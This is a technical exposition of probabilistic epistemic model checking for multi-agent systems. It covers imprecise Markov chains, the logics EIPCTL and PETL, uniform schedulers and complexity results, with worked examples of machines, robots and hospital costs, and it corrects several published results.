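A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that satisfy given constraints. In the four-state example, suppose a healthy machine (s1) stays healthy and running with probability 0.4, develops a hidden fault (s2) with probability f between 0.05 and 0.2, and finishes (s4) with the remaining probability, 0.6 − f. Each value of f gives one distribution over the next state, and the credal set for s1 contains them all. Its *extreme points* are the distributions with f = 0.05 and f = 0.2, and every other member is a mixture of these.

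A credal set gives its members no weights, so the modeller can specify a range for f without saying which values are more likely. Evidence for a range often doesn't settle that. A modeller who assumed that every value of f was equally likely could average over them and conclude that a healthy machine finishes with probability 0.84.

An *imprecise Markov chain* has a credal set in each row of its transition matrix. This can mean that the fault rate f has a single fixed value that nobody knows, or that f may change from one tick to the next. Termine's formal definition allows for change. It includes every process whose next-step probabilities always lie in the credal set of the current state, even if they depend on the whole history. It therefore covers a fault rate that climbs from 0.05 to 0.2 as the machine ages, and the modeller need not know how fast.

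For hitting probabilities without a time limit, fixed and changing transition probabilities give the same bounds, because the worst choice in a state is still the worst when the system returns there. With a time limit, the bounds can differ. Suppose a machine runs in cool conditions, hot conditions or some mixture of the two. At each tick in cool conditions, it finishes with probability 0.4 and otherwise keeps running. In hot conditions, it finishes with probability 0.5 and otherwise breaks down. If the conditions never change, the machine finishes within two ticks with probability at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. If the first tick is cool and the second hot, the probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. An imprecise Markov chain gives an upper bound of 0.7, which is valid but too high if the conditions are in fact constant.

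### The worst and best average at every step

In each round of value iteration, the checker now uses the smallest or the largest average of the successors' values that the credal set allows. For values v(s′), the *lower transition operator* gives each state s

the minimum, over all distributions p in the credal set of s, of the sum of p(s′) × v(s′) over all states s′

and the *upper transition operator* gives the maximum. Each of these is a small *linear program*, a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities p(s′), which must lie within their bounds and add up to one.

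When the constraints are intervals, the minimum is simple to find. The checker first gives each next state its lowest allowed probability. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the next state that has the lowest value and moving to the next lowest when that state reaches its upper bound. In s1 the lowest allowed probabilities are 0.4 for staying, 0.05 for a fault and 0.4 for finishing, which leaves 0.15. A machine with a hidden fault (s2) has a worse chance than a finished one (s4), so the checker adds the 0.15 to s2 for the minimum and to s4 for the maximum.

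The recursion for the *lower hitting probability* starts with 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. At each step, the target keeps the value 1 and every other state gets its lower average of the previous values. The *upper hitting probability* uses upper averages. For a healthy machine and the target "finished", this gives:

| Steps | Lower bound | Value for f = 0.1 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
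| 2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.812 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.912 |
| no limit | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |

The last row also follows from the equation for s1. With a constant f, h(s1) = 0.4 h(s1) + 0.25f + (0.6 − f), so h(s1) = 1 − 1.25f. This is 0.75 for f = 0.2 and 0.9375 for f = 0.05.

In larger models, the minimum makes the equations non-linear, so the checker can't solve them as a linear system. Termine and colleagues therefore iterate, relying on a 2019 proof by Krak, T'Joens and De Bock that the values converge. Each iteration requires solving one linear program per state. As with exact chains, a checker that stops too early can report a wrong bound.

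### Uncertain about the state and about the rate

An agent's knowledge now depends on two minimums, one over the credal sets and one over the states in the agent's equivalence class. When the fault sensor is clear, the technician's class is {s1, s4}, and the highest lower bound the technician knows for the probability of finishing falls from 0.875 to 0.75. The supervisor, which sees only the green panel, still knows a lower bound of 0.25 because its worst state is s2, where the machine already has a fault and f no longer affects the probability of finishing.

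Suppose the technician must know in s1 that the machine will finish with probability at least 0.8. The lower bound is 0.75 and the upper bound is 0.9375, so the model does not determine whether this requirement holds. It would hold if f were always 0.1 and fail if f were always 0.2. A checker that concluded from the lower bound alone that the probability is below 0.8 would report a failure that may not exist.

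If the rate is fixed and has only a few possible values, the modeller can instead put it into the global state. The model then contains one copy of the machine with f = 0.05 and another with f = 0.2. A technician who cannot tell the copies apart still knows only the bound of 0.75. This takes more states, but it can represent an agent that knows which copy it has from reading the maintenance records, or one that learns the rate from experience. A credal set can represent neither, because it belongs to the model and not to any agent's local state.

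### A logic for agents with uncertain rates

Troffaes and Škulj extended PCTL to imprecise Markov chains in 2013, but their version had no agents. Termine and colleagues added them with the *imprecise probabilistic interpreted system*, in which each row of an agent's transition matrix is a credal set. Their logic, EIPCTL (epistemic imprecise PCTL), replaces PCTL's probability operator with one that sets a threshold for the lower bound of a probability, one that sets a threshold for the upper bound, and one that places the probability in an interval. It uses the usual knowledge operators for individuals and groups.

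The interval operator has two definitions. In the 2021 paper, the lower and upper bounds on the probability must equal the ends of the interval, so a probability known to lie between 0.995 and 1 would fail the test "between 0.99 and 1". In Termine's thesis, the bounds only have to lie inside the interval, which is the sensible condition.

The belief operator also differs between the two works. The paper takes the minimum probability over the states in the agent's class, using the agent's own matrix. The thesis describes the operator in similar words, but it computes the probability of reaching a state that satisfies φ and lies in the agent's current class, divided by the probability of reaching the class. When the supervisor sees a green panel, its class contains no finished states. The thesis's formula therefore gives it a degree of belief of 0 that the machine will ever finish, although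 even a faulty machine has a 25% chance of finishing. The paper's definition is the better one to implement.

To describe the whole system, Termine and colleagues pool the agents' matrices. Pooling every combination of distributions from the agents' credal sets can take exponential time. With two extreme points per agent, 20 agents already have about a million combinations for a single row. They use an *outer approximation* instead, which gives intervals at least as wide as the exact ones. The lower bound for a move from s to s′ is

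L / (L + U)

where L is the product of the agents' lower bounds for that move, and U is the sum, over all the other next states, of the products of the agents' upper bounds. The upper bound swaps the roles of lower and upper.

The approximation can be loose because it sets all the other moves to their upper bounds, even if those probabilities are not possible together. This can happen even with one agent. If the agent's matrix has the row for s1 used above, the formula widens the probability of staying healthy from exactly 0.4 to an interval from 0.4/1.15 ≈ 0.35 to 0.4/0.85 ≈ 0.47. The lower bound uses a probability of 0.2 for faults and 0.55 for finishing, which cannot both hold.

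### Three agents and three states

Termine and colleagues illustrate the method with three agents, i, j and k, and a system with states 1, 2 and 3. From state 1 the system moves to 2 or 3, and from state 2 it moves to 1 or 3. Agents i and j cannot tell state 1 from state 2, but k can. The question is whether agent i knows, in state 1, that the system will reach state 3 within 150 steps with probability at least 0.99. This requires the lower bound on this probability to be at least 0.99 from both state 1 and state 2.

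The table lists each agent's interval and the pooled interval for the moves into state 3. The last column gives the smallest interval that contains all three agents' intervals, which the thesis uses as an alternative to pooling.

| Move | Agent i | Agent j | Agent k | Pooled | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.05–0.55 | 0.05–0.45 | 0.0003–0.6 | 0.05–0.6 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.12–0.75 | 0.05–0.85 | 0.0018–0.9855 | 0.05–0.85 |

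Termine and colleagues conclude that the lower bound reaches 0.99 from both states before step 150, so agent i knows that the probability is at least 0.99. This does not follow from their printed pooled matrix. In the worst case, the system alternates between states 1 and 2, avoiding state 3 for two steps with probability 0.9997 × 0.9982 = 0.9979 and for all 150 steps with probability 0.9979⁷⁵ ≈ 0.854. The lower bound at step 150 is therefore only about 0.146 from either state, and agent i lacks this knowledge. The bound would take about 4,400 steps to reach 0.99. With agent i's own matrix, which the belief operator would use, it takes 29 steps from state 1.

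The low pooled bounds come from pooling itself. All three agents put the chance of moving from 1 to 3 at 0.05 or more, but pooling multiplies their most pessimistic estimates as if each rested on separate evidence, and the result is 0.0003. The outer approximation plays no part, because it is exact for rows like these two, which each have only two possible next states. The union gives narrower intervals than pooling here, although the thesis calls it "the most conservative approach". With the union, the lower bound passes 0.99 after 90 steps, and agent i does know the formula. Whether agent i knows the formula therefore depends as much on how the modeller combines the agents' matrices as on the intervals themselves.

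Without a time limit, even the pooled matrix gives a lower bound of 1 on the probability of reaching state 3, since the system has some chance of reaching it at every step. If the two pooled lower bounds were 0 instead of 0.0003 and 0.0018, the system could avoid state 3 forever and the lower bound on reaching it would be 0. A guarantee that something eventually happens can depend on whether a tiny lower bound is above zero, which is hard to establish from data.

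### What a patient may cost a hospital

*Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (Termine, Antonucci and colleagues, 2021) applies interval methods to the costs of geriatric departments. A *reward model* attaches a number to each state, in this case the cost of a day spent in that state, and the checker bounds the expected total until the system reaches a target. For the upper bound, the checker adds the day's cost at each step to the highest average of the successors' values that the probability intervals allow.

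Termine's thesis works through the case with three departments. A patient is in acute care at £100 a day, in long-term care at £50 a day, or has left the hospital through discharge or death. Patients can move from acute to long-term care but not back. The first three rows of the table are the daily transition rates in the thesis, and the last two are the expected costs that follow if those rates are exact.

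| | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute care to discharge or death | 1.750% | 3.540% | 2.810% |
| Acute to long-term care | 0.031% | 0.187% | 0.149% |
| Long-term care to discharge or death | 0.120% | 0.130% | 0.180% |
| Expected cost from acute care | £6,300 | £4,600 | £4,800 |
| Expected cost from long-term care | £41,700 | £38,500 | £27,800 |

Termine argues that constant rates are unrealistic, because a patient in long-term care becomes more likely to die as time passes. He therefore *contaminates* each row by 3%, so that the new credal set contains every mixture of 97% of the original distribution and 3% of any other. He then takes the union of the three departments' intervals, since the hospital does not know which department the patient comes from.

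The budget is £40,000 per patient. The upper bound on the expected cost is 29,561 starting from acute care and 42,343 starting from long-term care. (The thesis prints these two results with dollar signs.) The hospital cannot tell which kind of care the patient is in, so both states are in one equivalence class. The hospital therefore does not know that the expected cost is within budget, even when the patient is in acute care.

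These bounds are less informative about the hospital than they seem, because the 3% contamination applies every day. It allows up to 3.2% of acute patients to move to long-term care each day, while the highest rate in the data is 0.187%, so the bound for acute care is about five times the highest cost under exact rates. The contamination also allows 3.2% of long-term patients to leave each day, so the lower bound on the expected cost of long-term care is only about £1,600. Department 1 exceeds the budget even with exact rates, so imprecision is not the cause.

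Termine also reports that a patient leaves before the costs exceed £40,000 with probability at least 0.95, whichever kind of care the patient starts in. The printed rates do not support this. £40,000 covers 800 days of long-term care. At the lowest rate the contaminated model allows, 0.1164% a day, the probability of leaving within 800 days is 1 − 0.998836⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Even for department 3, with its exact rate of 0.18% a day, the probability is only 0.76. His conclusion that an overrun is "a relatively unlikely event" is wrong for long-term patients, and a hospital that relied on it would set aside too little money.

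### Unknown rates as parameters

A *parametric Markov chain* keeps unknown probabilities as symbols. The checker solves the equations algebraically and returns a formula, such as h(s1) = 1 − 1.25f for the machine. By this formula, a healthy machine finishes with probability at least 0.8 exactly when f is at most 0.16, and reducing f by 0.01 raises the probability of finishing by 0.0125. The interval method returns only the bounds 0.75 and 0.9375, and a new range for f requires a new calculation.

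A symbol can also appear in several rows, meaning that the same unknown value applies in each. Suppose two robots decide who goes first by tossing a coin that may be biased. They toss it twice, and the first robot wins on heads then tails, the second on tails then heads. If both tosses match, they start again. If the coin lands heads with probability p, each winning result has probability p(1 − p), so p cancels out and a parametric checker finds that each robot wins with probability 1/2 for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

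An imprecise chain with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 lets the coin's bias vary within that range from toss to toss. In the best case for the first robot, it wins a given round with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and loses with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Its overall chance of winning is then 0.36/0.52 ≈ 0.69, and in the opposite case it is 0.31. These wide bounds are correct if someone can swap the coin between tosses, and the parametric answer is then wrong. If the bias is constant, the procedure is fair, but the bounds don't show it.

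Termine and colleagues rejected parametric chains because, they report, the method Baier and colleagues published in 2020 takes time exponential in the number of states, which limits it to small models. The difficulty also depends heavily on the number of parameters, because the answer is a ratio of two polynomials in them. A polynomial of degree 20 has at most 21 terms in one variable but can have about 30 million in ten. A model may therefore be manageable with one or two unknown rates even if it would not be with a separate parameter for every transition. The interval method needs the same number of linear programs per step however many rates are uncertain.

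Parametric chains therefore suit a design with a few constant rates that an engineer might be able to change. Intervals suit a system with many uncertain or drifting rates, and the intervals can be learned from operational data, as in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*. A formula in the parameters can also show whether improving a rate would give an agent the knowledge it needs. In s1, whenever f is at most 0.16, the technician knows that finishing has probability at least 0.8, but no positive value of f is low enough for the supervisor to know this.

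## Checking agents that choose their actions

Suppose the supervisor gets a service button. At every tick while the panel is green, the supervisor chooses between *run*, which lets the machine follow its usual transition matrix, and *service*. A service takes one tick, removes a hidden fault if there is one, and otherwise changes nothing. The panel stays green throughout, so the supervisor never learns whether there was a fault. Unless the supervisor's choices are fixed in advance, there is no single probability that the machine will finish.

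### Schedulers and what they may depend on

A *scheduler* is a rule that determines which action each agent takes. Once we choose a scheduler, the model becomes a Markov chain, and the checker can compute hitting probabilities as before. If the supervisor always chooses *run*, a healthy machine finishes with probability 0.875, and a machine with a hidden fault finishes with probability 0.25. If the supervisor always chooses *service*, the machine never finishes.

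A checker therefore computes the smallest or the largest probability over all the schedulers that the model allows. The smallest is right if an attacker makes the choices, or if the designer knows nothing about how the agent will behave. The largest is what a well-programmed agent could achieve. When several agents have different aims, both may be poor predictions. Parker's *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* describes methods for such cases that use game theory, including equilibria.

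If schedulers are unrestricted, the best rule is to run a healthy machine and service a faulty one. The machine then never breaks down and is certain to finish. But the supervisor can't follow this rule, because the panel is green in both states. A *uniform* scheduler must make each agent act the same way in situations the agent can't tell apart, which excludes such rules. If the scheduler is also *memoryless*, so that the action depends only on the current state, the supervisor can only always run or always service the machine when the panel is green. The best probability of finishing from a healthy state is then 0.875.

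| Rule while the panel is green | Finishes from healthy | Finishes from hidden fault | Uniform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always run | 0.875 | 0.25 | yes |
| always service | 0 | 0 | yes |
| run if healthy, service if faulty | 1 | 1 | no |
| service and run in turn, starting with service | 1 | 1 | yes, with memory |
| toss a fair coin at every tick | 0.94 | 0.63 | yes, randomised |

The fourth rule succeeds even though the supervisor does not observe the fault. After each service the machine is certainly healthy, and a healthy machine cannot break down within one tick, so every run has an even chance of finishing the task and no chance of ruining it. An analysis limited to memoryless schedulers misses this rule, and could also miss the best plan of an attacker who can count. Adding one bit to the supervisor's local state, to record whether the last action was a service, lets the analysis find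 the rule.

### The logic PETL and its two theorems

In 2018, Fu, Turrini and colleagues built uniformity into the logic in *Model Checking Probabilistic Epistemic Logic for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems*. Their PETL (probabilistic epistemic temporal logic) has the same formulas as Delgado and Benevides's K-PCTL, but P≥b(ψ) means that ψ has probability at least b under every uniform scheduler, whereas the earlier semantics also included schedulers that act on hidden facts. To state that some uniform scheduler gives success a probability of at least 0.8, one negates the statement that every uniform scheduler gives it a probability below 0.8.

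The knowledge operator keeps its usual definition. Agents in PETL do not know which scheduler is in force, so they cannot use it to rule out states. For example, if the supervisor services a healthy machine at every tick, a fault never develops, but an agent that sees a green panel still considers a hidden fault possible.

Fu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can check PETL in general if uniform schedulers may use memory, even with only one agent. Their proof uses *probabilistic finite automata*, machines that read a string of letters and move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some string leads to an accepting state with probability above a given threshold. Fu and colleagues turn the letters into actions of an agent that can only tell accepting states from the rest. The agent sees nothing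 new until it reaches an accepting state, so its scheduler amounts to a fixed string of letters. A PETL checker could therefore decide whether such a string exists for any automaton, which no algorithm can do.

The printed proof is a sketch, and it treats passing through an accepting state the same as ending in one. Adding a "stop" action fixes this. The action leads to success from accepting states and to failure from all others, and the agent sees nothing before using it.

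Memoryless schedulers make the problem solvable because there are finitely many of them. An agent with ten equivalence classes and two actions in each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such schedulers. The checker can quickly test a proposed scheduler on the resulting Markov chain, so deciding whether a suitable one exists is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can test in polynomial time. A PETL formula can nest probability operators, so the whole check may need to solve several of these problems in turn. The check is therefore in P^NP, the class of problems a polynomial-time program could solve with access to an NP solver.

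The check is also *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Fu and colleagues show this with a single agent and 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause on a list. Each clause contains three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and at least one of them must hold. The system draws a clause at random, and the agent then gives a value for each variable in turn. The agent succeeds if its values satisfy the clause. It doesn't see which clause was drawn, so a uniform scheduler must give the same values for all of them, and the agent succeeds with probability 1 exactly when those values satisfy every clause. If the best assignment satisfies seven clauses out of eight, the best probability is 7/8. The problem is hard because the agent cannot see the clause; if it could, it would only need to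 satisfy one condition in that clause, which is easy.

### Turning the choice of scheduler into equations

Trying every scheduler separately soon becomes impractical, so Fu and colleagues put the choice into the equations for the hitting probabilities. In the service example, let p be 1 if the supervisor runs the machine when the panel is green and 0 if it services it. With "finished" as the target, the equations are:

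- h(s1) = p × (0.4 h(s1) + 0.1 h(s2) + 0.5) + (1 − p) × h(s1)
- h(s2) = p × (0.2 h(s2) + 0.2) + (1 − p) × h(s1)

Both equations contain the same p because the supervisor cannot tell s1 from s2, and sharing the variable enforces uniformity. In general, the encoding has one variable for each action in each equivalence class of each agent, and exactly one of the actions in a class gets the value 1. A solver then looks for the values that minimize or maximize the hitting probability. This problem is a *mixed-integer non-linear program* because some unknowns must be whole numbers, others can be fractions, and the equations multiply unknowns together. Without the uniformity requirement, a linear program would be enough.

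The encoding needs an addition when the solver maximizes. If p = 0, the equations reduce to h(s1) = h(s1) and h(s2) = h(s1), which any number satisfies. Minimizing gives the correct value, 0, but maximizing gives 1, which would mean that a machine in permanent service is certain to finish. Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states that an action can connect in a loop.

Their remedy is to give each state a counter f, which is 1 for target states. Any other state may have a positive counter only if it can move, under the chosen scheduler, to a state whose positive counter is one lower. If a state has no such successor, its counter and its hitting probability h must both be 0. In permanent service, s1 leads only back to itself, so a positive counter would have to satisfy f(s1) = f(s1) + 1, which is impossible. Both f(s1) and h(s1) are therefore 0. If the supervisor runs the machine,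 s1 can move straight to the target, so its counter is 2.

### How long the checks take

Fu and colleagues added the method to an existing model checker, ePMC, and used Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints. Another solver, CPLEX, rejected the problems because they were not convex. In the main test, two robots cross a grid towards their goals, and each cell has its own probability of making a robot disappear. Neither robot knows where the other is. The table shows how long it took to find the largest and smallest probabilities that at least one robot reaches its goal.

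| Grid | States | Time for maximum | Time for minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 52 | 9 s | under 1 s |
| 2 × 4 | 97 | 128 s | 2 s |
| 3 × 3 | 112 | 447 s | 1 s |
| 2 × 5 | 156 | 659 s | 3 s |
| 3 × 4 | 196 | 5,411 s | 4 s |
| 4 × 5 | 720 | not reported | 78 s |
| 6 × 5 | 2,080 | not reported | 565 s |

Computing the maximum takes about 42 times as long with 196 states as with 97, reaching an hour and a half. Fu and colleagues say the minimum is faster to compute because it doesn't need the counters and so has fewer constraints. The minimum was also easier to confirm, since it was 0 and a single scheduler that keeps both robots away from their goals proves this. To confirm a maximum below 1, the solver has to exclude every better scheduler.

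The number of states alone does not predict the running time well. In a second test, one robot takes pictures and the other looks for water, and their movements are not random. Finding the minimum probability that they obtain both a good picture and a water reading took 697 seconds with 9,216 states and about four and a half hours with 22,500. The minimum was again 0 because a scheduler may never use the sensors, so a worst case over all schedulers is of little use for assessing robots that are meant to cooperate.

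### What the robots know and what they can do

On the 2 × 5 grid, Fu and colleagues also asked for the largest probability that neither robot ever disappears and that robot 1 always knows they are in different cells. They repeated the question for the robots' distributed knowledge, which pools what the two can see. They also varied what each robot sees of the other.

| What each robot sees of the other | Robot 1 always knows they are apart | They always know it together |
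|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.338 |
| whether it is in the same cell | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| whether it is within two steps | 0 | 0.622 |

In the top row, robot 1 knows its own cell but cannot exclude that the other robot is there too, so from the start it does not know that they are apart, whatever the robots do. Their pooled information gives both positions, so together they always know when they are apart. Therefore, 0.338 is the highest probability of staying apart without either robot disappearing.

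A sensor that detects a robot in the same cell is enough to give robot 1 this knowledge. It doesn't improve the best probability, because the robots learn nothing useful from it until they have already met. The longer-range sensor does improve it, to 0.622, since each robot can now move differently when the other is near. But "within two steps" includes the same cell, so robot 1 knows that they are apart only while they are more than two steps apart. The result of 0 means that no memoryless uniform scheduler gives the robots any chance of surviving and staying that far apart forever. Information in these systems therefore changes what the agents know in a given state and also gives them more schedulers to choose from.

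The zero in the top row depends partly on PETL's rule that agents do not know the scheduler. Two robots that had agreed to stay in separate rows could be sure, in the ordinary sense, that they would never meet. Under PETL, robot 1 would still not know this, because another scheduler could have brought them together. A designer whose robots store a shared plan should include the plan in their local states.

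Checking the pooled question with no sensors took 60 seconds, compared with 659 seconds for finding the best chance of reaching a goal on the same grid. "Always apart" means the same as "never together", so the solver can minimise the probability of failure and use the simpler encoding.

### Approximate search and cheaper bounds

*EPMC Gets Knowledge in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), which uses the later spelling of the tool's name, presents an extension called EPMC-PETL. The extension accepts agents and knowledge formulas in an enlarged version of PRISM's modelling language. It offers the exact method and an approximate one based on UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). UCT explores a tree of possible choices through random trials, mostly of choices that have done well so far but occasionally of ones it has rarely tried.

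*Model Checking for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems*, the journal version of Fu and colleagues' work, reports that UCT did better than the exact method in most experiments. UCT handled larger models and could return its best result so far at any time. Its results can vary with the random numbers used, so the paper recommends a longer time limit. Neither algorithm covers randomised schedulers, although choosing by coin toss does better than every deterministic memoryless rule in the service example.

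If the approximate method finds a scheduler that reaches a target with probability 0.3, and the checker computes that probability exactly, then the maximum probability is at least 0.3. If the target is a disaster, this refutes a claim that the risk never exceeds 0.2. But a search that finds nothing above 0.2 does not prove the claim, since it may have missed a worse scheduler.

For a claim of this kind, an engineer can first drop the uniformity requirement and run an ordinary probabilistic model checker. Every uniform scheduler is a scheduler, so a limit that holds for all schedulers holds for the uniform ones, including those with memory. In the service example, a healthy machine breaks down with probability at most 0.125 whatever the supervisor does, even if the supervisor could see the fault. This shows that the risk stays below a required limit of 0.15, so the engineer doesn't need to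 search for uniform schedulers. If the ordinary check fails, the claim may still hold for uniform schedulers, because the scheduler that exceeds the limit may rely on facts the agent cannot see.

### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing which one

Suppose a machine has a hidden fault in either pump A or pump B. The technician can't tell which pump is faulty and can replace only one. Replacing the faulty pump repairs the machine, but replacing the other ruins it. In each of the two possible states, either "always replace A" or "always replace B" is certain to work. Both rules are uniform, so in PETL the technician knows that a successful uniform scheduler exists. But the technician doesn't know how to repair the machine, because neither rule works in both states.

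This also affects the encoding. Fu and colleagues describe the optimal values for all states as a single solution of their program. Here the maximum is 1 in both states, but no single scheduler achieves it in both, so a checker has to solve the program separately for each state.

Logics of strategy can express the difference. The best known is ATL (alternating-time temporal logic), whose formulas describe what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions for agents with limited information. In the *objective* version, the group's strategy has to succeed from the actual state. In the *subjective* version, the same strategy has to succeed from every state that a member considers possible. The technician can repair the machine in the objective sense but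 not in the subjective one. The paper's systems contain no probabilities, but even so, when the model lists its states one by one, questions about a single step can be solved in polynomial time in the objective version and are NP-hard in the subjective one.

Huang and Luo (2013), in *A logic of Probabilistic Knowledge and Strategy*, add probabilities. In their logic PATEL*, a group can enforce a goal with probability at least d if it has one uniform strategy that achieves this against every uniform strategy of the other players. They average over the states the group cannot tell apart, using weights that the modeller supplies, whereas He and colleagues require success in each state. If the technician gives pump B weight 2/3, replacing B achieves the repair with probability 2/3. One of their applications is a pursuit game, where they use a formula to express that the evader has a strategy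 to avoid capture with probability above 0.8.

The separate weights can conflict with the rest of the model. In Huang and Luo's first example, one action takes a player from the start to each of three states with probability 1/3. The player cannot tell two of these states apart, and repeating the action reaches the goal with probability 1/2 from one and 2/3 from the other. From the start, this plan succeeds with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 7/18. Huang and Luo give the two similar states weights of 1/3 and 2/3, so the probability of reaching the goal from there is 11/18, or 0.61. But the system reaches both states equally often, and equal weights give 7/12, or 0.58. A requirement that the probability be at least 0.6 would therefore be met only with Huang and Luo's weights. They acknowledge that deriving the weights from the model remains an open task.

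One of their complexity results also needs a qualification. They list PCTLKn, the part of the logic in which strategy formulas concern all players together, as checkable in polynomial time. Their argument works for the knowledge operator, which ranges over every memoryless strategy, uniform or not. But PCTLKn can also express that all players together have a good uniform strategy, and Fu and colleagues' 3SAT construction shows that checking this is NP-hard even with one player.

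More recent work makes such logics more expressive. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) introduces PAMC, a logic for random systems. PAMC can express everything ATL can, and algorithms for checking it have been implemented. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (2024) adds degrees of observability to probabilistic strategy logic.

Wang's *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015) gave "knowing how" its own operator. *How Lucky Are You to Know Your Way?* (Castro, D'Argenio and Fervari, 2025) added probabilities to it. An agent knows how to reach a goal with probability q if it has a plan, a fixed sequence of actions, that succeeds with probability at least q from every state where the starting condition holds. In the paper's example, someone has to leave a building during a fire and raise the alarm. They come out either at a panic button,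 which always works, or at a place where they can only make a phone call, which works with probability 0.9. The ramp leads to each with probability 0.5. Of the two staircases, one leads to the button with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the plan "stairs" does not specify which to take.

| Plan | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|
| ramp, then button | 0.5 |
| ramp, then phone | 0.45 |
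| stairs, then button | 0.1 |
| stairs, then phone | 0.09 |

The person therefore knows how to escape and raise the alarm with probability 0.5. No algorithm can check this kind of know-how in general, because a fixed plan is again a string of letters for a probabilistic automaton. The same is true of a second version, in which the agent regards some plans as equally good and every plan in such a group has to succeed. If the two ramp plans form a group, the group guarantees a probability of 0.45.

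A third version lets the agent switch between the plans in a group as events unfold. After the ramp, the person presses the button if there is one and phones otherwise, which succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. An algorithm can check this version in polynomial time if a finite automaton describes each group of plans. The checker takes the minimum over all ways of switching within the group, including ways that depend on facts the agent cannot see, so it only has to solve an ordinary linear program.

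The guarantee is cautious for the same reason. It holds however the agent picks among the plans, as long as the agent can tell which actions are available, but it does not reflect any benefit from choosing well. In another of Castro and colleagues' examples, two plans each succeed with probability 0.5, but switching between them in the worst way lowers the probability to 0.1. An agent that could see its state and chose well would succeed with probability 0.9.

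## What the checks cost

A checker can run out of time or memory even when the agents only watch, so that there are no schedulers to search through. The time and memory needed depend mainly on the size of the model and on how much of the past the agents remember. For some formulas about an agent's probabilities, no algorithm exists.

### Listed states and short descriptions

Two published results seem to contradict each other. Termine and colleagues describe the time for a check as polynomial in the number of states, while Wan and colleagues describe the problem for PCTLK as *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems a program can solve using memory polynomial in the length of its input, however long it takes. The class includes NP. Its complete problems are the hardest in it, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

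Both results are correct, but Termine and colleagues measure the input by the number of states, while Wan and colleagues measure it by the length of the description that generates the states, such as a program in PRISM's language. If each of five agents has ten yes-or-no facts in its local state, a page of code can describe the 50 variables, but they allow 2⁵⁰ global states, or about 10¹⁵. A checker that stored one eight-byte number per state would need nine million gigabytes, and at a billion states per second, a single averaging step would take 13 days. Time that is polynomial in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the number of variables.

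Models with short descriptions are hard to check because they can simulate computers. Fifty yes-or-no variables can represent 50 bits of memory, and each step of the model can carry out one instruction of a program that uses that memory. The formula "with positive probability, eventually halted" is then true exactly when the program halts. A fast checker for these models could therefore quickly predict what any program with limited memory will do.

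A checker does not have to store all the states at once. To find out whether the system can get from one state to another within 2⁵⁰ steps, it can try every possible halfway state and check each half the same way. The halving goes 50 levels deep, and the checker stores three states of 50 bits each at every level, so it needs less than a kilobyte in total. This takes far too long to be practical, because the checker recomputes the same answers instead of storing them. Similar memory-saving methods exist for solving the linear equations that give hitting probabilities.

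The knowledge operator adds little computation, since each K requires only one more pass through the states. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) proves that deciding *validity*, or whether a formula is true in every model, is also PSPACE-complete. Unlike model checking, this problem takes only a formula as input. The paper also finds several fragments of its logic in which validity is decidable in polynomial time. A designer could use a validity test to check whether one requirement implies another before any design exists.

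A small model can also take a long time to check if it settles slowly. Solving the equations for hitting probabilities takes polynomial time, but value iteration may not. Suppose a machine must pass 20 self-tests in a row before it can run. It passes each with probability 1/2, and any failure sends it back to the first test. Once it has passed them all, it finishes its task with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down. This model needs only 22 states, but the machine takes about two million ticks on average to pass all the tests. Each round of value iteration accounts for one more tick, so the checker needs nearly ten million rounds to come within 1% of the right answer. With 40 tests, it would need about ten trillion.

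### Why histories are harder for probability than for knowledge

With three possible readings, an agent with perfect recall may have to distinguish 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories after 20 ticks.

To answer questions about one agent's knowledge, the checker only needs to track the set of candidate states, and a model with four states has at most 15 non-empty sets. That set isn't enough for questions about probability. As the panel stays green, the supervisor's probability that the machine is healthy keeps falling towards two thirds without repeating a value, so the checker would have to deal with infinitely many beliefs.

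Van der Meyden and Patra proved that some checks are impossible when an agent has perfect recall. No algorithm can determine, for every finite Markov chain, whether the agent's probability for a basic fact exceeds a threshold c at some time on some path. An algorithm does exist for formulas that contain knowledge but no probabilities.

An example shows how the proof works. Suppose that a machine receives a random order at each tick, either "cut" or "drill", each with probability 1/2. The supervisor sees the orders but not whether the blade is aligned. The blade starts out misaligned, and each order affects it as follows:

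| Order | Chance that an aligned blade stays aligned | Chance that a misaligned blade becomes aligned |
|---|---|---|
| cut | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| drill | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The supervisor's probability that the blade is aligned is 0.6 after "cut" and 0.66 after "cut, drill". Two more drill orders raise it to 0.696 and then 0.718, so it can exceed 0.7, but it can never exceed 0.75. A "drill" order changes a probability of x to 0.3 + 0.6x, which is below 0.75 whenever x is. A "cut" order changes it to 0.6 − 0.1x, which is at most 0.6.

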